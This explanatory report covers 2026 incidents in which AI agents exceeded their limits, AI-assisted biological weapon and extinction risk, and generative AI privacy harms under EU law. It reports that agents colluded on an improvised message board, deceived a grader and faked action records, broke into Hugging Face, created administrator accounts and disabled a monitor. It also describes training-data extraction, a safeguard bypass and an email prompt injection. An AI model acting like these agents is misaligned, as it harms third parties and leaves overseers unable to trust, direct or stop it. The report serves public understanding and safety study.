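In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It gave each agent a program with a known flaw and told it to break in using only that flaw, then retrieve a secret string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, because it wanted to know the most the models could do. The agents ran in closed environments that were supposed to isolate them from the internet.

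Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models have never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some of them found that they could leave notes in a shared store of software packages. In their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

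Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce flags without breaking into anything, and they could have got full marks by submitting them. But they had read the research paper that describes the test, and inferred from it that a grader would check how they had got the flags. They spent days on ways to deceive that grader, although OpenAI ran no such check.

This search led some of them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that users had left exposed online. About 700 agents joined the attack that followed. They ran their own code on 41 units of Hugging Face's data-processing system, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. OpenAI says the agents were searching for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to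 learn how the grader worked, since many had concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI learned of its own part only after an alert on 19 July about separate activity in its research systems. It connected that activity to Hugging Face a day later. It then blocked the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the unreleased research model behind most of the attack.

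Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. According to the lawsuit, Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with what the agents had done. The agents had copied private data and altered one private code repository, though the change never reached Hugging Face's products. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

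### Other cases in 2026

Anthropic's incidents look more like set-up mistakes. The company disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and by September it had reported four cases. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes all four as security tests that Anthropic had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Opus 4.7, which was meant to attack a fictional company, reached a real business with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. An internal research model compromised unrelated accounts before stopping.

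In the fourth and oddest case, an early version of Opus 4.6 got into a third party's system and read a user's personal information after its own attempts to abort had failed. This is nearly the opposite of a machine resisting shutdown, but the model still breached the user's privacy.

In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in its tests of models from the two companies. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models had shown a tendency towards social engineering, which means deceiving people to get access. This is some evidence against the idea that weakness at persuasion will hold an AI back, though a count of actions doesn't measure how often such tricks would work on a wary target.

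OpenAI has disclosed many more cases since the summer, not always promptly. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) reports that the public first heard from Reuters that agents had hijacked a German wiki forum. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then set up a disclosure framework and published six incidents under it in September. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

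California's lawsuit alleges at least 80 cases in which OpenAI's agents exceeded their limits. OpenAI rejects the state's account and objects to being singled out for an industry-wide problem. METR's records support OpenAI's claim that other companies have the problem too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers, in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

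In September OpenAI shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. According to Inc. Russia, by November there were also reports of a delay to GPT-6.2 Astra, though OpenAI had not confirmed any link to the incidents. OpenAI has agreed to let four outside groups study its unreleased models and training data, but it keeps the right to withhold material.

### Loss of control, or bad tests?

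The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in November that "significant loss of control events" are already happening, and that OpenAI lost a large part of its computing infrastructure to its agents. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last.

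A milder interpretation is that the tests were badly isolated and the agents were trying to get a high score. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In later experiments, OpenAI ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products, and the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

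The milder view is probably right about the cause, but the second premise describes that same cause. OpenAI wanted agents that could exploit a given flaw, but the agents it trained pursued a passing grade instead. It also found a possible explanation. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into where the original was stored and copied it. The copy earned a reward, which made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI's review showed that this kind of cheating increased over the training runs behind the July incident.

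The agents' behavior also supports the third premise, that resources and access are useful for almost any goal. They collected credentials, widened their access and tried to alter the records of their own actions to get a test result, so such behavior does not require a grand or hostile goal.

The pursuit of high scores doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior, however. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. OpenAI suspects that the models learned to cooperate when they were trained to work in official teams, and then did so in situations where nobody had asked for teamwork. If so, the agents had acquired a habit that can lower their own scores, and their developers learned of it from the damage it caused.

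None of this shows a lasting hostile aim. One agent, which had assigned hundreds of tasks on the board, seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found no connection to the test. The transcripts of at least 96 of about 1,300 agents contained faked records of actions. But wherever Wijk and colleagues found an agent reasoning about such tampering, it was trying to fool the automatic grader, not people.

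That evidence has weaknesses. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. They had six days on site and far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They say they cannot rule out that the model misled them.

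Whether what happened in July counts as loss of control depends on the definition. If it means that people can no longer correct or stop the system, July doesn't qualify, because OpenAI stopped it. In September, a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control more broadly, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that definition Russell has a good case, since nobody at OpenAI was directing or constraining those agents for more than a week.

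No agent in these cases is known to have withstood a determined shutdown. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents waited for it to come back. Partial measures worked less well. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff decided that the test could continue. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July OpenAI took the compromised package store offline and replaced it, then restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents had a new message board running. On 19 July, agents built on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

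Detection was the weak point. Cheap AI monitors are among the most promising safeguards, but in October Rao (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* that agents had switched one off. The same month, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical and had discovered them only months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. An off switch is of little use while nobody knows about an incident.

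## Could people using generative AI cause human extinction?

Someone who wants to kill could use an AI system that has no dangerous goals of its own, so much of the dispute about what goals training produces doesn't apply to misuse. Biological weapons are the main worry because a contagious germ keeps spreading after its release, while a bomb kills only within its range. A language model could lower the skill an attacker needs, allowing a few amateurs to attempt what once took a trained team.

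### The steps of a biological attack

An attacker would have to get through five steps, and a model wouldn't help equally with all of them.

| Step | What the attacker needs | What a language model might add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | The wish to cause mass death | Little |
| Knowledge | An understanding of the science | A lot, since it can explain research and answer follow-up questions |
| Materials | Equipment and supplies, some of which sellers restrict | Help with planning, but not the goods themselves |
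| Laboratory skill | The ability to do delicate work over many days | Instructions and advice when something fails |
| Spread | A way to infect many people before health authorities react | Some planning, though much depends on the germ |

A model's help with one step of an attack is useful only if the attacker can manage the others, such as getting the supplies. A model might help a trained biologist more than a novice, because the biologist may lack only one piece of specialist knowledge and can tell when the model's answer is wrong. Broad and Metz report in *AI could possibly end humanity* that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had foiled several efforts by scientists whose research could have led to biological weapons.

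Most early evidence came from written tests, which mainly measure knowledge. Trials with human participants were rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists seven AI companies, of which only Anthropic had reported such a trial. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only the internet, and another could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Such a trial measures how good a plan looks on paper, but does not test whether a supplier would sell to its author or whether the author could do the laboratory work.

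### A trial in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the laboratory step directly. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The filters that normally block dangerous requests were off.

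For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

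Other results favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices would complete such a task without AI, the best guess is that 14 would complete it with AI, but the number could plausibly be from 7 to 26.

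The trial is fairly good evidence against a huge effect, but it was too small to provide more than weak evidence against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group did that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

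In the study, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and supplies wrong. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks and didn't ask anyone to connect them into one project. But the models tested are now more than a year old, and later ones may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

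### Anthropic's judgement of its own models

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Anthropic's two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower threshold, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher threshold, CB-2, could do the work of experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons.

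In April 2026 the company thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the thresholds. In the June system card for *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources. On 1 September it placed Mythos 5.1 between the two thresholds as well, "with some uncertainty".

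The CB-1 finding and the finding by Hong and colleagues can both be right, although they seem to conflict because they concern much the same kind of person. Anthropic's models are newer, and a model can give meaningful help to people who still mostly fail. Only a new trial with 2026 models could show whether more novices would now succeed in the laboratory.

Anthropic is judging its own products here against thresholds it set itself. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes how the company reworded the CB-2 threshold in 2026. The old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, whereas the new one requires a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. On this description, the new wording looks harder to meet, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

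MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, points out that the judgement on CB-2 depends heavily on tests that take a lot of human work. As far as its reviewers know, Anthropic last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May. Outsiders can't easily repeat tests that need scarce experts and a model without safeguards.

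The company has a commercial interest in finding that its models are safe enough to sell. Critics who suspect AI companies of using warnings to advertise their power would instead expect it to overstate the danger. But if the company admits that a model has reached CB-1, it has to block some paying customers' legitimate requests in biology, which makes that admission somewhat more believable than its assurance about CB-2.

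### Could an attack kill everyone?

In May 2025, RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The report examines whether AI could kill every human if it tried, not whether it would try, and doesn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

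They examined three scenarios:

- **Nuclear war.** The world has more than 12,000 warheads. Even if AI launched all of them, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. People live too far apart, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland.
- **Pathogens.** A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone it reached, but someone would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. They could not rule extinction out.
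- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

The heating scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. RAND's team called it a true extinction threat but found it unclear how AI would help cause it, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). It would also require enormous industrial production to be hidden from everyone who might stop it, which would be much harder than concealing work in a single laboratory.

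In all three scenarios, the team thought extinction was plausible only if someone intended it, and that even then it would be very hard to achieve. They concluded that an AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control the necessary physical systems, be able to persuade people and avoid detection, and be able to keep going without human support.

RAND studied an imagined attacker that is an AI, so its findings need some adjustment for misuse by people. Human attackers would already have the aim of causing extinction, and they can do physical work without robots. RAND's team thought that various human actors could plausibly carry out an attack with a new pathogen in the future. But human attackers would have more trouble killing the last survivors, because they would have to survive their own pandemic and then hunt down isolated communities while fuel supplies and transport failed. That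 is the best reason to doubt that misuse alone would end in extinction.

An attack wouldn't have to kill everyone directly to cause human extinction. RAND's team notes that an attacker could combine several methods, and that a small, scattered population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on such dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence wouldn't have to limit itself to the three methods RAND examined. It also thinks anyone who wants power would seek control before killing everyone. It cites the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which by its count killed 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender. Once in control, an AI or a team of people led by one could take as long as it liked to kill everyone else.

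This is a fair objection to treating RAND's result as reassurance about every existential risk, including permanent dictatorship. But foreign armies helped free the Netherlands after five years. Rotterdam shows that a conqueror can seize a country with few deaths, but not that he can keep it or would want to kill everyone in it.

### Who would try?

Governments have the best resources for a biological attack, but they have strong reasons not to launch one. Broad and Metz point out that a state using a biological weapon would invite retaliation. A state that released a highly contagious germ could also kill its own population.

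Deterrence is much weaker against a lone attacker or a small sect. They may expect to die or hope to avoid being identified, and they have no country to lose. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make an anthrax weapon in the 1990s and killed people with a nerve agent. It had money and trained scientists, yet its anthrax attack failed. A lack of skill has so far helped protect the public from such attackers, so a model that supplied the skill would be dangerous even if it had no effect on governments.

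Broad and Metz weaken their article by claiming that a single gallon of anthrax, suitably distributed, could end human life. They give no source, and anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so an attacker would have to expose billions of people. Nearly all of the difficulty is in that distribution, which they address only with the word "suitably".

They also quote the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, founding head of the Allen Institute for AI. Asked whether he worries more about an AI that escapes from a laboratory and kills millions or a virus that does the same, he says "it is no contest" and picks the virus. This has some force as an objection to fears of runaway AI, though he gives no figures for either danger. It is not a reason to worry less about misuse, because if viruses are the greater worry, software that could help someone make one is a greater worry too.

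### Catastrophe, extinction and policy

Nobody has shown that a language model has enabled a biological attack, but there is evidence for several of the steps towards a catastrophe. Small groups have tried to build biological weapons, models can explain much of the science, and one developer says its models could help people who have basic training. To conclude that extinction could follow, one also has to assume a pathogen or combination of attacks far worse than any in history, and some way to reach the survivors.

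Published estimates don't settle how likely that is. Broad and Metz cite Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly 1 in 30 chance that a pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe within a century, but his figure doesn't isolate AI's contribution and includes catastrophes other than extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to calculate the odds that AI will kill off humanity, and that people who give a probability of "doom" don't all mean extinction.

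Some people think the difference between mass death and extinction matters little for policy, because many of the same precautions help against both. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. He also recommends AI safety research, even to people who don't believe in the extinction risk. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises at RAND about a virus made with the help of AI. The proposals include biological surveillance, early warning and better intelligence. A health agency that detects an unusual infection early can save lives without knowing whether the germ would have killed a million people or everyone. So can a company that screens users' conversations for signs that someone is trying to make such a germ.

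The gap matters more when a measure would require people to give up a lot. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development over an uncertain extinction risk, because people would lose benefits they value. The gap also affects which protections to choose. A remote, self-sufficient refuge for a few thousand people might save the species, but it would do almost nothing for the millions who could die in a more ordinary pandemic.

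## How does generative AI harm privacy now?

Complaints about privacy concern products that people already use, and every main kind of harm has documented cases. It is much harder to tell how common these harms are, because companies keep their training data and their users' conversations private.

### Personal data in the training set

Developers get much of their training text by scraping, which means running programs that visit web pages and copy what they find. These programs copy job seekers' CVs along with encyclopaedia articles, so names, dates of birth and other identifying details end up in the collection. *Generative AI and data protection* (Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that EU data protection law applies as soon as these details are collected, before anyone has trained a model.

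Few companies publish what they scraped, so the best evidence comes from open collections. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Rachel Hong, Jevan Hutson and colleagues examined about 0.1% of CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. They found credit cards, passports and more than 800 job application documents that they could match to real people. CommonPool's makers had used software to blur faces, but the researchers estimated that it had missed about 102 million.

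Scraping is probably the most widespread harm in this section, since anyone who has posted online under their own name may be in a training set. In *Expanding the paradigm*, Zeide (2025) objects that people published this material with varying expectations of privacy, and that many don't know about its new use and can't control what follows. A sceptic can answer that one post among billions makes no difference to its author unless something about the author is later revealed.

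### When a model recites its training text

If the same passage occurs hundreds of times in the training text, the model may assign such a high probability to each next word that it can reproduce the whole passage, which is called memorisation. An accountant whose phone number appears at the bottom of every page of a large website is more at risk than someone who posted a number once. Ruschemeier notes that larger models memorise more, and that removing some of the duplicates reduces the problem but doesn't end it.

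*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) describes the classic experiment. The researchers had GPT-2 generate hundreds of thousands of passages, picked 1,800 that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 contained text from the training data word for word. One gave a person's name, address, email address and phone number. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" for ever. After a while it sometimes stopped and printed training text instead. With about $200 worth of queries, they collected more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text, and 16.9% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details.

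More recent studies have mostly used books, because researchers can check the output against the original. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) bypassed the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got it to reproduce about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. GPT-4.1 reproduced only about 4% before it refused to continue. Models clearly still memorise text, and the safeguards of commercial products vary a lot.

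But people quote Harry Potter all over the web, whereas a private person's address may appear there once. The book experiments are therefore weak evidence of how many people's details a model could disclose. The risk is probably low for a given private person and higher for people whose names appear in widely copied news stories or court records.

### Working out who wrote something

A model can also infer personal facts that the writer never stated. Suppose someone complains online about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work. Drivers in Melbourne turn this way to keep clear of the trams, so the writer probably lives there. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) uses this example and tests language models on 520 real Reddit profiles. GPT-4's first guess about traits such as location, income and sex agreed about 85% of the time with the judgments of people who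 had studied the same profiles, though some of those judgments may have been wrong.

In 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, by Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, showed that language models can go beyond inferring people's traits and identify them by name. The researchers selected users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, then removed the details that directly identified them. A language model extracted clues from the posts, a search found people with similar clues in their profiles, and a model compared the candidates and either chose one or made no match. The researchers ran similar tests on Reddit accounts. When they set the system so that 90% of its matches were correct, it identified up to 68% of the people, while the best method without a language model identified almost nobody.

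With 1,000 authors, that best result would mean 680 correct matches and about 76 wrong ones. A wrong match can be worse for its victim than a correct one, for instance if an employer is looking for the author of a leak.

The Hacker News users had openly linked to their real names, so they probably wrote less carefully than a whistleblower would. Nobody knows how often people use models to identify authors outside research, since a stranger who feeds old forum posts to a model leaves no trace that the author could find. Much of an anonymous author's protection used to come from the hours an investigator needed to identify them, and software can now do that work. Removing the author's posts from the training data wouldn't prevent this, because the model needs only general knowledge, such as where drivers make hook turns.

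### What users tell chatbots and agents

Users share medical symptoms, contracts and accounts of family quarrels with chatbots. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details, according to the Garante's decision on the case (2024). OpenAI estimated that the payment leak could have affected 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

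Conversations can also leak without a software bug. In August 2025, Forbes reported that Google's search results included more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. Users had pressed a "share" button, which created a public web page that search engines could find. Many presumably thought they were sending a link to one friend.

Agents create another privacy risk because they read text from strangers while they have access to private files. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant might later follow them and pass on data from the user's files without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Two of the 2026 incidents involved no attacker. One of OpenAI's agents wrote scripts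 to copy outgoing email, and an early version of Opus 4.6 read a stranger's personal information.

Each known leak affected a small share of users, but other leaks may have gone undiscovered. Even without a leak, the companies store conversations and sometimes read them, partly to look for misuse.

### Invented crimes and sexual images

A model with little information about a person can still produce a fluent biography, because it picks likely words whether or not it has the facts. When the Norwegian Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. This was false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made the story more believable. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf in March 2025.

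OpenAI has tested how often its models invent facts about people. In its April 2025 figures, its o3 model gave false answers to 33% of questions about public figures, and the smaller o4-mini to 48%. Those models are old and were tested without web search, so the rate in current products could be much lower. Complaints are few, but most people never learn what a chatbot has told somebody else about them. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) mentions one complaint in Poland about invented biographical details.

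Sexual images are the clearest case of serious harm. "Nudify" apps take a photograph of a clothed person and generate a naked body to fit the pose. The Garante's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026) notes that most known victims are women and some are children. In 2025 the Garante restricted Clothoff, an app run from the British Virgin Islands, and warned users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff that making and sharing such content without consent can break data protection law and may be a crime. It also received 854 reports about intimate material that someone had spread or threatened to spread. Most concerned blackmail by strangers, and the total doesn't separate generated images from real ones.

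The scale grew when image generation became part of a social network. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced on X around New Year 2026. It estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that seemed to show children. The group didn't analyse users' prompts, so it couldn't tell how many of the images were made from photographs of real people.

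On 23 February 2026 data protection authorities responded together. The EDPB's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy* counts 61 of them. (The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's national authorities coordinate their work.) The text, published by Jersey's authority as the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026), singles out image and video generators built into social media, and lists four principles for anyone who develops or uses such systems:

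- strong safeguards against the misuse of personal information and against intimate images without consent, above all of children
- openness about what a system can do, what users may do with it and what happens if they misuse it
- an easy way for people to ask for the removal of harmful content, and a rapid response
- extra protection for children, with information that they and their parents can understand

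In the statement, the authorities remind companies that existing law applies, but they name no company and create no new duties. They say they aim to share information about their approaches, which can include enforcement. The signatories include the authorities of Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, but none from the United States.

### Why deletion is hard

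Personal information is harder to delete from a language model than from a database, where a company can remove a customer's row and check that it is gone. Each passage used in training slightly changes billions of numbers in the model, and other passages change the same numbers, so nobody can identify which ones hold a particular person's address.

The easiest remedy is to filter the model's output. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name "Brian Hood". Hood is an Australian mayor whom an earlier version had falsely described as a convicted criminal. Such a filter stops the false story, but it also prevents the chatbot from naming anyone else called Brian Hood, and it leaves the model itself unchanged.

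Filtering the training data works better if developers do it before training. Software can recognise phone numbers and card numbers by their format, but it has much more trouble recognising a story that identifies someone by mentioning their rare illness and small village.

After training, developers can try unlearning, which means training the model a little more so that it becomes less likely to produce certain text. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that after unlearning by methods that also try to preserve other abilities, models still retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Rounding the models' numbers to save memory, as many people do to run a model on a cheaper computer, raised the figure to 83%. Unlearning had changed the numbers so little that rounding undid most of its effect.

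The only sure way to remove the data's influence is to train a new model without it. For a large model, this is far too expensive to do for every request, and it works only if the developer finds every copy of the data. Retraining without some people's details can also lead a model to recite other people's details that it hadn't recited before, as *Privacy Ripple Effects* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) found. And if a company has already released a model for download, retraining doesn't change the copies on other people's computers.

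### What European law requires

The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to any company that offers its services to people in the EU. A company needs a lawful basis for everything it does with personal data. Developers can't rely on consent for scraping because they can't ask everyone whose data they collect, and they can't rely on a contract because they have none with most of those people. Ruschemeier concludes that only "legitimate interest" remains. To use it, a company must pass all three steps of a test set out in the case law of the EU's Court of Justice.

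A company might want to train a chatbot on posts about bicycle repairs that a woman has written under her own name on a public forum since 2012.

1. **Does the company have a legitimate interest?** The interest must be lawful, clear and real. Making money from a chatbot qualifies, so most companies pass this step easily.
2. **Is it necessary to use her data?** If the model would learn just as much about brakes from posts without names, the company has no need of her name.
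3. **Do her rights and interests outweigh the company's?** It matters whether she could reasonably expect this use when she wrote, what the model might reveal about her, and how easily she can object.

The third step was meant for cases where someone can weigh one person's situation. Ruschemeier argues that mass scraping makes it almost impossible even to identify the individual interests at stake, so the law gives no satisfactory answer.

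Two other duties are hard for AI companies to meet. Personal data must be accurate, and a company must correct or erase false data without delay. But a chatbot writes new text for each question, and Ruschemeier says that correcting one false answer doesn't correct the next. People also have a right to have their data erased in certain cases, such as when a company has used it unlawfully, but data is far harder to erase from a trained model than from the training files.

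Much therefore depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in July 2024 that it doesn't. On this view, a language model stores fragments of words and the relations between them, not records about people, so merely keeping one on a server doesn't count as processing personal data. People could still assert their rights over the model's inputs and outputs.

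In December 2024 the EDPB took a stricter line in Opinion 28/2024, which Ireland's authority had requested during a pause of nearly a year in Meta's plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts. Under the Opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract those data directly from the model or obtain them, intentionally or not, by asking it questions. Authorities must decide case by case, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

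If a model passes the EDPB's anonymity test, the GDPR no longer applies to the model itself, even if its developer trained it unlawfully, though it still applies to what users type in. If the model fails, unlawful training can also make later uses unlawful, and an authority can even order the developer to erase the model. Developers therefore have a strong reason to reduce memorisation. The extraction experiments support the EDPB's position over Hamburg's, because if anyone can retrieve text about a person word for word, the effect on that person is the same as if the model kept a copy.

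Some critics make the broader complaint that data protection law assumes someone can say which data a company uses, about whom and for what purpose, and that a general-purpose model trained on much of the web fits none of these assumptions. One response is to relax the law, and the European Commission is moving somewhat in this direction with a proposal on legitimate interest in AI training. Ruschemeier agrees that the law fits these models poorly but sees the poor fit as a danger to fundamental rights. Zeide reaches a similar conclusion about the United States, where separate laws protect health, financial and children's data. She wants rules that protect groups of people and take effect before harm occurs.

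The other common criticism is that the harms are overstated, because most scraped text was already public. This is partly right about extraction, since a search engine may find the same address faster. But it doesn't apply to someone whom a model has falsely linked to a murder, or to a schoolgirl whose classmates have generated a naked picture of her. The criticism is also weaker for inference, because people published their forum posts without their names.

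### The Garante's case against OpenAI

On 30 March 2023, ten days after the bug that exposed chat titles, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it suspended the ban and ordered OpenAI to make changes. OpenAI made its privacy policy more visible and gave Europeans a form to opt out of having their data used for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. It also introduced age checks.

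The investigation went on. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists what the authority accused the company of:

- It had not reported the March 2023 leak to the Garante.
- It had not identified a lawful basis for training before it started.
- Its privacy notices were inadequate.
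- It had no system to check users' ages.
- It had not carried out an earlier information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

OpenAI appealed, arguing that the fine was excessive and far above its Italian revenue at the time. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision on jurisdictional grounds. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company handling data in several EU countries answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, and about three weeks later Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment. The court held that the Garante should then have sent the case to Ireland.

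The Garante had sent Ireland the violations it considered ongoing and kept those it believed had ended before the Irish subsidiary gained recognition. The court rejected this distinction, partly because a 2019 EDPB opinion said that such changes of authority "mainly" concern continuing violations. The court took this to mean that they can concern finished ones too. The judge upheld the first of OpenAI's ten objections without ruling on the other nine, so the court didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

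The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), presumes that Ireland will take up the accusations against OpenAI. Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that it can, because the conduct ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. If they are right, no authority can now punish what OpenAI did at launch. They also warn that other companies could benefit from the court's reasoning. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. Under that reasoning, DeepSeek could halt all these cases by opening an establishment in the EU before any authority reaches a decision.

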